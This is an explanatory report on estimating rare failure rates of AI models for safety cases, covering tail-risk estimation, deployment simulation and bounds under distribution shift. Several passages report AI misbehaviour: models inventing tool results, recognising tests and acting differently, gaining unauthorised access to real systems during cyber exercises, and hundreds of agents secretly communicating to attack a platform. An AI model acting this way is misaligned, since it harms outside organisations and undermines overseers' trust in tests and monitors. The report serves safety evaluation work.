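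To predict the risk from unseen queries, the researchers had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each and estimated the harm probability of every version. They then used a random 30% of the versions as an evaluation set to forecast the worst case in the rest. They took the forecast directly from the measured distribution instead of fitting a curve to its tail. This avoids having to choose a shape for the tail, but it can't forecast anything worse than the worst query already measured. Because the split was random, most of the "unseen" queries were also rewordings of requests in the evaluation set.

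### When nobody can find a failing input

Importance sampling fails if testers cannot find any failures to reweight. In 2024, the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* set out a programme for estimating the probability of catastrophic behaviour without finding an input that causes it. The centre is especially concerned about a model that behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test. Such a model might miss those signs so rarely that no search would find an example, yet still be far more likely to act catastrophically than a harmless model.

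*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives an example of how researchers could estimate an output's probability without finding an input that produces it. SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles any input into a string of 256 bits. Finding an input that produces a chosen string is infeasible, but researchers can estimate the string's probability by treating the output as random. For a neural network, the Alignment Research Center imagines a catastrophe that requires 20 internal features to be active at once. If each is active 1% of the time and they are independent, the probability is 10<sup>−40</sup>, which researchers can calculate without ever seeing all 20 active together.

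The centre proposes starting with a distribution of inputs and working out, layer by layer, the approximate distribution of the network's internal signals. The distribution at the last layer then gives an estimate of the probability of a catastrophe. The centre also explains why this version fails. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the next computes it again and checks that the two answers agree. They always agree, but a layer-by-layer estimate treats them as independent coin flips and puts the probability of agreement at 50%. In 2024 the centre said its methods had not yet beaten importance sampling.

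Wu and Hilton, who work at the centre, ran the first test on very small language models with one, two or four layers. They estimated how often each model would choose a particular next token (a word or part of a word) on random inputs from eight distributions. They used about 4.3 billion samples to find the true probabilities, which were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, but allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs of the model.

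The main alternative tested against importance sampling splits each recorded internal signal into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and recombines them in every possible pair. This turns 65,000 real samples into more than 4 billion artificial ones. The method beat ordinary sampling but did worse than two kinds of importance sampling. All of these tests concerned a single token, while a harmful action by an agent usually involves a long series of steps.

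Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reused the same benchmark and found that the ranking of methods depends on how one scores errors. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's results using the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no triggering input and estimated zero. The recombination method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

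Parulekar and Liu propose a method that breaks a rare event into easier stages. An event with a probability of 1 in a billion might consist of nine stages that each succeed one time in ten. Their algorithm keeps the internal states that come closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats this until some produce it. Multiplying the stages' success rates gives the estimate. This method was usually more accurate than the recombination method when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. The recombination method did better when underestimates counted much more, because it mostly overestimated.

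For a safety case, overestimating a failure rate is safer than underestimating it, but a method's tendency to overestimate on three tiny models doesn't make its estimate an upper bound for a large one. Parulekar and Liu's method also assumes a distribution for the model's internal signals, and they traced some of its worst underestimates to assumed tails that didn't match the actual ones. The method therefore still requires choosing a tail, in this case for the internal signals.

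Parulekar and Liu also describe a 2026 paper by Wu and others that estimates rare events without sampling in wide, randomly generated networks, where it can outperform sampling. This is closer to what the Alignment Research Center hopes for, but trained language models have structure that random networks lack. Other recent methods still rely on sampling. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) covers whole passages of text, and its experiments, as Angell and colleagues describe them, measure readability in a model trained on children's stories. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) offers an estimator that works without access to a model's internals but requires an explicit distribution of prompts.

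### The same distribution before and after release

These estimates, like any failure rate measured in tests, apply after release only if real queries come from the distribution tested. Jones and colleagues say they "do not study distribution shifts between evaluation and deployment queries". They hope that for many risks "historical queries are representative of future ones", but accept that attackers may adapt their queries to the model and that users may put it to new uses. They add that data from a beta test would help only partly, because queries also change over time.

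Their experiments could not have revealed this kind of problem, because the evaluation and deployment queries came from the same pool. The same is true of Angell and colleagues' forecasts. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) trains agents so that their worst cases are easier to forecast. It also splits each set of training tasks at random into a small set for fitting and a larger one that stands in for deployment. The accuracy figures therefore apply only to changes in volume.

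Angell and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B had about a 1 in 8 million chance of answering one request harmfully, but a 28% chance when the request was reworded with the same meaning. If customers of the invented service started phrasing their requests differently, perhaps because a popular website published a template, the ten highest scores from the old phrasing could poorly predict the highest scores from the new phrasing.

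The Alignment Research Center warns that, after a shift in inputs, its own estimates could be "highly uninformative about the true probability" of catastrophe. It suggests estimating the probability over a wider distribution, for instance by adding noise to the training inputs. A wide enough distribution will include any input that causes a catastrophe, but many of its inputs will be unrealistic, so the estimate will not match the failure rate in use. A deceptive model might also recognise an opportunity that testers could not construct, such as a message containing the solution to a puzzle that nobody has solved yet. The centre hopes eventually to use the model's own information about its future inputs, but it has no working method for this.

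## How and why failure rates change between testing and use

Testing and real use can differ in five ways. Users may ask for different things than testers did. The developer may change the model, its instructions or its tools. Attackers may adapt. The model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Many copies of an agent may also share a flaw or influence one another, so they fail together.

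New kinds of request change P(x) in the formula for the failure rate, and a new model changes F(x). Interacting copies of a model are harder to account for, because the formula treats each run as isolated.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how far such changes move the rates of a real product. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, replayed old ChatGPT conversations with a model that OpenAI had not yet released. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

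1. Draw a random sample of user messages from conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has catalogued yet.
4. Fix a grading procedure for each kind of misbehaviour and count how often it occurs. This share is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same procedure to real conversations with the new model and compare.

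The study covers the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and uses about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The researchers tracked 20 categories, including eleven for harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and nine for conduct, such as inventing a tool's results. GPT-5 graded the last reply in each conversation.

For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the researchers made their forecasts when the outcomes already existed. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when the model was already in use but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

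A developer about to release a model may first want to know which problems will get worse. Across three launches, there were only 13 cases where a real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the baseline, a set of prompts that had made earlier OpenAI models misbehave, did so in 7 (54%). Three of the baseline's six misses concern extremism, where its prompts produced no unsafe answers from any model and so could not indicate a change. Without those three cases, the gap narrows to 9 out of 10 against 7 out of 10. The baseline covers only nine of the 20 categories. Across all 20, the simulation predicted the direction of large changes correctly 84% of the time.

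The simulation also predicts the rates themselves. Across 60 pairs of category and launch, forecasts and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Forecasts can correlate this well and still have large errors, because the real rates vary widely. GPT-5.4's ranged from about 2 to 320 per 100,000 replies, so even a forecast that only separated common problems from rare ones would correlate well. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate.

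The table gives six of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Claiming to have finished work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Presenting uncertain claims as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
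| Stating facts its own reasoning contradicts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast was furthest off for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The rate was predicted to fall steeply, but it tripled, to 21 times the predicted level. If the invented company had made the same error, it would have expected 170 serious failures a month, well below its ceiling of 1,000, and then had 3,520.

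### The case for assuming nothing changes

It takes much less work to forecast that every rate will stay the same. Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that their simulation would be more accurate than this assumption, but their results did not support it. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). It had at first looked better because the researchers had miscopied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

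The simulation also outperformed rate estimates from the older prompt tests in six of nine categories. This result just passes the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.047), but the researchers do not treat it as confirmatory because they corrected an error in the baseline after seeing the outcomes.

Assuming that failure rates stay the same is therefore a reasonable default, at least between neighbouring versions of one chatbot. Nine of the 20 rates changed by a factor of less than 1.5 when GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-5.2, and for those nine the old rate was usually a better guess than the simulation's estimate. For the other 11, the simulation was closer in eight cases. A developer doesn't know beforehand which group a category will fall into, and the large changes are the ones that could invalidate a safety case. The rates of calculator hacking and of inventing tool results both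 rose about 3.2-fold. The same rise would take the hypothetical company's upper bound from 3 to about 9.5 in 100,000, just under the ceiling of 10.

The old rate also exists only for problems that someone already measures. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers later found that an audit of simulated replies would have revealed it before release. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, and the behaviour was fairly common.

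For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. The researchers designed it to find any behaviour that occurs in at least about 3 of every 100,000 replies, assuming it never misses one that appears ten or more times. A new kind of failure just below that threshold could happen nearly 300 times a month at the invented company's volume.

### Changed requests or an unrealistic test

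A forecast can miss because users' conversations have changed since the sample, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 reply to the openings of its own later conversations. The total error is then a product:

real rate ÷ forecast = (real rate ÷ simulated rate on new conversations) × (simulated rate on new conversations ÷ simulated rate on old conversations).

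The ratio in the first bracket is the environment error, since it compares the same model on the same conversations in different surroundings. The ratio in the second bracket is the effect of the shift in traffic. The two can offset each other. If the simulated environment made failures look three times too rare and the old conversations made them look twice too common, the forecast would be only 1.5 times too low and would seem more trustworthy than it was.

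For the worst forecasts, including the one for calculator hacking, the error from the test environment was much larger than the remaining error. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main cause was test software that generated replies differently from the live product, a problem they have since fixed. If they are right, much of the apparent change after release came from a flaw that was already in the test.

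A factor of 2.5 would raise the invented company's bound to 7.5 in 100,000, still under the ceiling. But this figure describes successive versions of a chatbot over a few months, and the researchers warn against treating it as evidence that forecasts stay accurate after a sudden change in what a model can do. Adding the payment tool in the earlier example was such a change, and replaying old traffic would not have revealed the tool's failures.

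The researchers also roughly tested how much worse the forecasts get when the requests are old. They repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection that people contributed in 2023 and 2024 while using earlier ChatGPT models. The typical error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better in a category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the loss of accuracy may come from WildChat's different users rather than its age. WildChat is still usable for an outside auditor who has no access to private logs.

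### Changes within a single release

A model's failure rates also change while it is deployed under the same name. Williams and colleagues compared how much weekly rates varied during each model's deployment with how much they changed from one model to the next. For the median category, rates varied more within a single model's deployment, but the categories that changed most had their larger changes when a new model was introduced.

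Users account for only part of this variation. OpenAI also changed the system prompt and made other adjustments during the same weeks, and chance probably contributes too. The GPT-5.1 sample has about 50,000 conversations a week, so a problem that occurs in 5 of every 100,000 conversations would appear only two or three times a week. The researchers had drawn old conversations from a long period, and they now think the most recent traffic might have given better forecasts.

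Small changes in a model's context can greatly change how often it fails. Anthropic replayed parts of a cybersecurity exercise in which its model Claude Opus 4.7 had reached a real company's website and treated it as part of the task. The model acted against the site in about 69% of replays. Adding a record that showed the site belonged to an established business barely changed the rate, to about 67%. A banner stating that access was not permitted reduced it to about 23%, and a firmer note from the operator reduced it to zero. Customers of the invented service would write their own instructions, so tests with one careful set of instructions would be a poor guide to the failure rate for customers who leave out such a note.

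A new model can be worse than its predecessor in some respects even if it is better in others. OpenAI reports in its system card for GPT-5.6 that the model is more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in agentic coding tasks.

Attackers adapt too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes malicious use that has evolved since the company's 2025 reports, so a developer cannot assume that next year's hostile requests will resemble those in last year's logs.

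### What the simulation leaves out

The conversations that Williams and colleagues used cover only some uses of OpenAI's models. They come from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They exclude temporary chats, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, the coding agent Codex, conversations with attached files, and requests that other companies' software sends through OpenAI's API. The model also writes only one reply per conversation, so a failure that develops over many turns may not appear.

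The invented company's agent would fall almost entirely outside this sample. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls whose results depend on files and websites, and a developer can't safely run an unreleased model on live systems. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees, the researchers used a second model to simulate the tools' responses. This model had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

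A judge model was then given one real and one simulated session and asked which was real. Without these aids, it picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time. With all of them, it did so 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. A session can look real and still contain too few or too many failures, so a more useful check was to simulate the same model that had produced the real sessions and compare misbehaviour rates, which were similar.

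These rates all depend on the graders. The same grader assesses both the forecast and the outcome, so a failure it misses is absent from both, and the forecast still looks accurate. For some categories, the grader has to read the model's written reasoning. For example, a reply counts as a fabricated fact when the reasoning indicates that the statement is untrue. If a future model writes down less of its reasoning, the measured rate could fall while the true rate stays the same.

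Simulations are also likely to miss rare catastrophes. Williams and colleagues give the example of a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. In the hypothetical service, this failure would occur about once a month. Sampling risky conversations more often would help only if the old conversations contain the conditions that cause the failure.

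### When a model recognises a test

A model that can tell a test from real use may fail at different rates in the two, even on identical tasks. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own past work and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Tests were often recognisable by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called "solution".

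This shows that GPT-5.2 can recognise tests when asked. It need not be thinking about the matter while it works, so the researchers also searched the reasoning it wrote during the tasks:

| Sign in the model's written reasoning | Real conversations | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|
| States that it is in an alignment evaluation | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasons about how people oversee or grade it | 0.12% | 0.84% to 76% |

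In simulated deployments, these two rates and the rate of recognition on request were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real conversations. This is one of the stronger arguments for the method, because a model replying to a genuine user message has few clues that it is in a test.

If an agent can tell when it is being tested, a test record with no failures can lose most of its value for a safety case. Suppose the invented agent recognises 99% of its test runs as tests and always behaves well in them. Only the other 1,000 runs show how it behaves when it takes a task to be real. If it has no failures in those runs, the upper bound on its failure rate rises to 3 in 1,000, thirty times the ceiling. This is the least favourable case, and the OpenAI study does not show that GPT-5.2 behaves so differently when it recognises a test. The company could not rule this case out by adding more tests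 of the same kind, because the agent would recognise those too.

Anthropic's simulated hacking exercises suggest that models can behave worse in a test they believe is fake, the opposite of the usual worry that a model will behave better when it knows it is being watched. The only solution to each exercise lay outside the permitted scope. Over 150 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82%, compared with 31% and 33% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In its reasoning during every harmful run, the model had described the situation as fake in some way. Mythos 5 described the whole environment as fake in 76% of its harmful runs, and in the other 24% it described the computer systems as real but the people as bots or actors.

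Recognizing a test may bias a model's measured failure rate in either direction, so a developer can't correct for it by adding a fixed safety margin. Models can also mistake real use for a test. In real incidents, two of Anthropic's models wrote that they were in a simulation while operating on the open internet. Anthropic later concluded that their reasoning was biased towards this view despite considerable evidence against it, so their harmful actions shouldn't be treated as innocent errors.

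Anthropic also warns against reading 82% as a failure rate in use. An automated auditor was trying to provoke harm, and nobody knows how often real users create the same combination of an impossible task and unclear permission. In the formula, the experiment estimates F(x) for a few unusual situations but leaves P(x) unknown. Anthropic says that building tests that represent a model's behaviour in deployment is an open research problem.

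### Two incident counts that do not compare

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 test runs from its own records in which a model could have obtained internet access. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports three incidents, spread over six runs (about 4 in 100,000), in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

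The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, says in its *Incident Report* that agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. This is roughly 1,900 times Anthropic's figure, but the two numbers measure different things.

Anthropic and AISI tested models under different conditions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that the company's models got online through a misconfiguration, while AISI had granted access deliberately. Anthropic's prompts had told the models that they had no internet connection. AISI's 122 runs all used one difficult challenge, and in some of them a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. Anthropic's 141,006 runs covered much more varied tests, so most of them may never have put a model in a similar position.

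The two bodies also counted different events. Anthropic counted successful intrusions into real organisations. AISI counted actions beyond the scope of the test, including failed attempts, and found no resulting real-world harm. A failed attempt to deceive someone would add to AISI's total but not to Anthropic's.

AISI's 8% is an average over seven models that behaved very differently. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions that AISI catalogued, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (about 3%). The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs. A different mix of models would have changed the overall rate even if each model had behaved the same way. The runs were also not independent, because later agents reused accounts and material that an earlier one had left behind.

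In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, which it had missed in its first search because it overlooked a set of runs with internet access. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of work and found no further case of similar severity. Dividing the seven affected runs by that total gives about 1.5 in 100 million, nearly 3,000 times lower than the rate from the first review. Most of the difference comes from the denominator, which now includes many transcripts in which such an incident was unlikely.

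All of these runs were done without the cybersecurity safeguards that developers add to released models. Anthropic's later analysis suggests that the safeguards on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. The counts prove that the behaviour is possible and are useful for deciding what to test, but they do not give a failure rate for a product used by ordinary customers with its safeguards on.

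### Many failures from one cause

Engineers call failures "common-cause" when they share one cause and so do not occur independently. The Hugging Face attack is a large example. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) after its investigators had worked at OpenAI for six days. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, supposedly isolated from one another, on a set of hacking tasks. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

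These 700 agents had much in common. About 95% were copies of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The creators of the task set estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be attacked in the intended way, and the agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. All 700 agents could reach the same software repository. They turned it into a message board, which made one agent's discovery available to hundreds of others.

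The 58% is the share that joined the attack among the 1,200 agents that had found the message board. Most of the agents launched never found it, so the figure doesn't show that an agent of this kind has a 58% chance of joining an attack. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, the 700 that took part were at most 3.5% of those launched. Neither rate describes an agent on its own, since METR found that the group reached milestones that no member could have reached alone. For estimating how often such attacks happen, the 700 cases are closer to one observation than to 700 independent ones. The counts are also approximate, because METR left much of the analysis to AI agents that made errors.

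A failure rate per run does not show whether failures are spread out or happen together. Suppose an agent runs 10 million times a month, and each run has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of failing. The monthly total will nearly always be between 900 and 1,100 failures. Now suppose the agent never fails in ordinary months, but in one month out of 100 a shared flaw, perhaps in a tool that every copy uses, makes 1% of runs fail. The long-run rate is still 1 in 10,000, but the company would see 99 months without a serious failure and then 100,000 in a single month.

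If all 100,000 test runs took place in one month, there is a 99% chance that it would be an ordinary month and the test would miss the problem. The runs would produce no failures and the usual upper bound of 3 in 100,000. That bound would be wrong because the runs share a condition that varies from month to month, and the test has sampled that condition only once. The harm per failure could also be higher, because a support team that could handle 1,000 failures a month might be unable to handle 100,000 at once.

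To learn about shared failures, the company would have to test copies together and treat each group as one observation. It could divide its 100,000 runs into 100 separate batches of 1,000 agents and give the agents access to the same tools as in real use. If no batch suffered a shared failure, the company could conclude with 95% confidence that the probability of one is below about 3% per batch. This is a much weaker claim than the one about single runs, and it would cover only interactions that can arise among 1,000 agents in the time allowed.

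Shared causes of failure also weaken the case for adding a second model as a check, because the earlier estimate of one joint failure in 100 million runs assumed that the two models fail independently. Anthropic tested whether new monitors that read a model's reasoning would have caught its incidents. They would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's written claims that its environment was simulated led the monitor to the same conclusion. If a checker relies on the agent's mistaken account, the two will fail together much more often than once in 100 million runs.

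## How far a bound holds when the distribution shifts

If a developer can limit how much the mix of requests will change, it can calculate how high the failure rate might rise. Let P be the distribution of situations in testing and Q the distribution in use, with failure rates p and q. For the invented service, p is at most 3 in 100,000, the 95% bound from its clean test record. The limit on q depends on how far Q is from P and on how the developer measures that distance.

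### Four ways to measure a shift

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event. A serious failure is an event, so if the distance is d, the failure rate can rise by at most d:

q ≤ p + d.

Chi-square divergence starts from the ratio Q(x)/P(x), which is how many times likelier situation x has become. It takes the squared difference between this ratio and 1, averaged over P. If the divergence is c, then:

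q ≤ p + √(c × p(1 − p)).

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average logarithm of the same ratio, taken over Q. There is no simple formula for the bound. The assessor treats "failure" and "no failure" as the only two outcomes and searches for the largest q whose divergence from p is within the limit K:

q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ K.

The developer can also cap the ratio itself. If no situation becomes more than M times likelier, then:

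q ≤ M × p.

Two outcomes are enough because the worst case has a simple form. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis*, and Birghila, Aigner and Engelke (2021), in *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence*, show this for large families of divergences that include KL and chi-square. The most harmful Q multiplies the probability of every failing situation by one factor and shrinks the probability of every other situation by another. (Birghila and colleagues define total variation so that it is twice the distance used here.)

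The table applies each limit to the invented service. The last column shows what the same limit would allow for ordinary failures, such as unfinished tasks, if they occurred in 10% of test runs.

| Limit on the shift | Highest rate of serious failures | Serious failures a month | Highest rate of ordinary failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation of 0.01 | about 1% | 100,000 | 11% |
| KL divergence of 0.01 | 0.28% | 28,000 | 14.5% |
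| Chi-square divergence of 0.01 | 0.058% | 5,800 | 13% |
| No situation more than twice as likely | 0.006% | 600 | 20% |

Only the cap keeps the service under its ceiling of 1,000 serious failures a month. Its bound on serious failures is lower than the others because it stops extra probability from concentrating on a few dangerous situations. The cap is looser in other respects, since it lets ordinary failures double. *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues, 2019) tabulates relations by which a cap of 2 permits a chi-square divergence of up to 1, a hundred times the limit in the table.

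In the earlier example, payment tasks went from 0% to 1% of runs when the company connected its agent to payment systems. If the rest of the mix stayed the same, the total variation distance is 0.01. The other three measures are infinite because these tasks had zero probability in testing. The total variation bound of about 1% still holds, but it is consistent with every payment task failing.

All four formulas assume that the agent has not changed. After a model update, they still hold for the joint distribution of situations and outcomes, but the developer can no longer measure the shift using the requests alone.

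### Why small shifts can overwhelm small rates

A chi-square divergence of 0.01 can raise the ordinary failure rate from 10% to at most 13%, but it can multiply the rate of serious failures by 19. The largest possible relative increase is √(c(1 − p)/p), where c is the divergence and p is the original failure rate, so it grows as p gets smaller. When almost all runs are safe, a shift that replaces a tiny share of them with failures can add many times the original number of failures.

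Average performance would give little warning. Suppose the agent completes 90% of its tasks, and serious failures become ten times as common, rising from 3 to 30 in 100,000. Even if every extra failure replaces a completed task, the completion rate falls only to 89.973%. With about 330,000 runs a day, chance moves the daily figure by more than that. The service would have 3,000 serious failures a month, three times its ceiling. A total variation distance of 27 in 100,000 is enough to cause this increase, and 7 in 100,000 could take the service to its ceiling.

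### Adding new traffic to the old

Total variation allows for every new situation to end in failure. A developer who knows something about the new traffic can do better by splitting the failure rate into two parts. If a share s of runs is new and fails at rate r, while the rest behaves as it did in testing, then:

q = (1 − s) × p + s × r.

Suppose 0.1% of the service's traffic is new and fails 5% of the time. In every 100,000 runs, the new traffic adds 5 failures and raises the total from 3 to about 8, which is still below the ceiling. If the new runs failed 10% of the time, or if there were twice as many of them, the total would be about 13.

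The company can put a limit on r with few runs. If 59 runs on a random sample of the new traffic produce no failures, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate there is below 5%. Getting the same assurance by retesting the whole mix would take tens of thousands of runs. Combining this limit with the earlier one lowers the overall confidence, in the worst case to 90%.

Estimating s is harder when the new runs carry no label. Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems*, use the same split to estimate the accuracy of image models in use. A detector flags inputs that look unlike the training data, and they correct the flagged share for the detector's own mistakes:

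s = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

If the invented company's detector catches 95% of new runs and wrongly flags 1% of familiar ones, it flags 1.094% of all runs when 0.1% of traffic is new, and nearly all of those flags are false alarms. If the company believes the false-alarm rate is 1.1% instead of 1%, its estimate of s drops to zero. If it believes the rate is 0.9%, the estimate doubles and the calculated failure rate exceeds the ceiling. On five image datasets, Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues' estimates of accuracy were typically off by 0.01 to 0.1. Errors of that size may be acceptable for judging overall accuracy, but even 0.01 is 100 times the service's ceiling.

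The detector can be more useful as a safeguard. If the company sends every flagged run to a person, only the 5% of new runs that the detector misses go ahead unchecked. They add about 0.25 failures per 100,000 runs instead of 5, provided the missed runs are no more dangerous than the others. Staff would have to check about 109,000 runs a month.

### Reweighting old tests for a new profile

If the new mix contains only familiar kinds of task, the developer may not need new tests. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, model the operational profile explicitly in their assessment. A developer who keeps the profile separate in this way can replace it when users change and give each old test run the weight Q(x)/P(x), its probability under the new profile divided by its probability under the old one.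 Importance sampling uses the same weighting, but here the developer applies it after testing ends.

Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 test runs were refunds, and refunds later grow from 2% to 20% of use. Each refund run now gets a weight of 10, and each other run a weight of about 0.82. Because a few runs count for so much, the record holds less information than its length suggests. Statisticians express this as an effective sample size:

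effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights).

For the invented company, it is about 37,700 runs. Dividing 3 by this number gives a bound of 8 in 100,000, just under the ceiling.

That shortcut is too optimistic for a record without failures. All the serious failures might occur in refunds, where the company has only 2,000 clean runs. Those runs limit the failure rate on refunds to 3 in 2,000. Refunds make up a fifth of all runs, so the overall bound is 30 in 100,000, three times the ceiling and ten times the original bound. The formula with a cap of M = 10 gives the same result. Another 4,000 clean refund tests would bring the overall bound down to the ceiling.

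Reweighting also assumes covariate shift, meaning that the agent still fails as often in each situation as it did before. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) point out in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* that the developer must know the ratio of the two distributions or approximate it well. With four or five kinds of task, the developer can find the ratio by counting the tasks of each kind. With free-form requests and files, the developer would have to estimate it from examples, and the estimate would be least accurate where examples are scarce.

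Reweighting the test results can't account for payment tasks, because testing included none. If the company rescales the remaining weights to add up to 100%, it in effect assumes that payment tasks fail at the average rate of the others.

### Worst cases in the tail

Distributionally robust optimisation is a method for making decisions when the probability distribution is uncertain. The analyst defines an ambiguity set, usually every distribution within some radius of a reference distribution, and finds the worst result in the set. The method then picks the decision whose worst result is best, but a developer who only wants to bound a failure rate doesn't need this last step. Each of the four formulas above gives a worst case of this kind.

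Blanchet and Murthy apply the idea to extreme-value models, where the reference is a curve fitted to the largest observed values. They use a family of measures called Rényi divergences, which have an adjustable order α. An order of 1 gives KL divergence, and an order of 2 depends only on chi-square divergence. Higher orders count large ratios more heavily. For α above 1, the shape parameter of the worst-case tail is:

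worst-case shape = fitted shape × α ÷ (α − 1).

A fitted shape of 0.2 becomes 0.4 with an order of 2, and 0.25 with an order of 5. The radius of the ambiguity set doesn't appear in the formula, so a smaller radius lowers the worst-case probabilities but doesn't make them fall any faster far out in the tail.

KL divergence gives much heavier tails. If the fitted shape is zero, the worst-case shape is 1, which is so heavy that the average outcome may be infinite. If the fitted shape is already positive, the worst-case probability falls only with the logarithm of the outcome. Both results hold however small the radius is, and Blanchet and Murthy consider the estimates useless for many purposes. *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Renyi divergence* (2013) also rejects the standard KL approach for rare events and uses Rényi divergence instead.

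For the invented company's risk scores, the fitted curve with a shape of zero put the probability of a serious failure at 2 in 100 billion. Under a chi-square divergence of 0.01, that probability can rise to about 5 in 10 million, or five failures a month, while a KL divergence of 0.01 allows about 6 in 10,000, or more than 6,000 a month. The fitted probability is over a million times smaller than the 3 in 100,000 from the pass/fail tests, yet its KL worst case is less than five times smaller than theirs. This is because KL divergence limits only an average, and a very rare event adds little to that average even when its probability has grown enormously.

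Birghila and colleagues find that the worst-case tail depends even less on the fitted tail when they use Wasserstein distance. In its simplest form, this is the average distance that probability must move to turn P into Q. Moving a little probability a very long way adds little to this average, so even a small ambiguity set contains very heavy tails. The worst-case tail then depends on the radius and on how the analyst measures distance, but not on the fitted shape. If the company allowed an average movement of 0.01 points in its risk scores, the worst-case probability would be about 6 in 10,000 with a fitted shape of 0 and 7 in 10,000 with a shape of 0.2, even though the fitted probabilities differ by a factor of more than 100,000.

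A cap on the ratio has the opposite problem, because it forces the true tail to fall at least as fast as the fitted one. Birrell and colleagues call this untenable in many cases. Their example uses failure times for 124 lithium-ion batteries, very few of which failed unusually early. An engineer would want to know what happens if early failures are more common than the fitted curve implies, by a factor that grows at the earliest times, but a cap rules this out. Their method instead lets the analyst specify how the tail might change, then uses Rényi divergences to build a matching set of distributions.

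In an example with rainfall data, Blanchet and Murthy's worst case is fairly moderate. They fitted an extreme-value curve to 48 years of annual maximum daily rainfall in south-west England. Their estimate of the amount exceeded once in 100 years was 98.6 mm, give or take 17.7 mm. With an order of 2 and a radius of 0.05, the worst case was about 132 mm. In that case, daily rainfall could exceed 98.6 mm about once every 31 years instead of once every 100.

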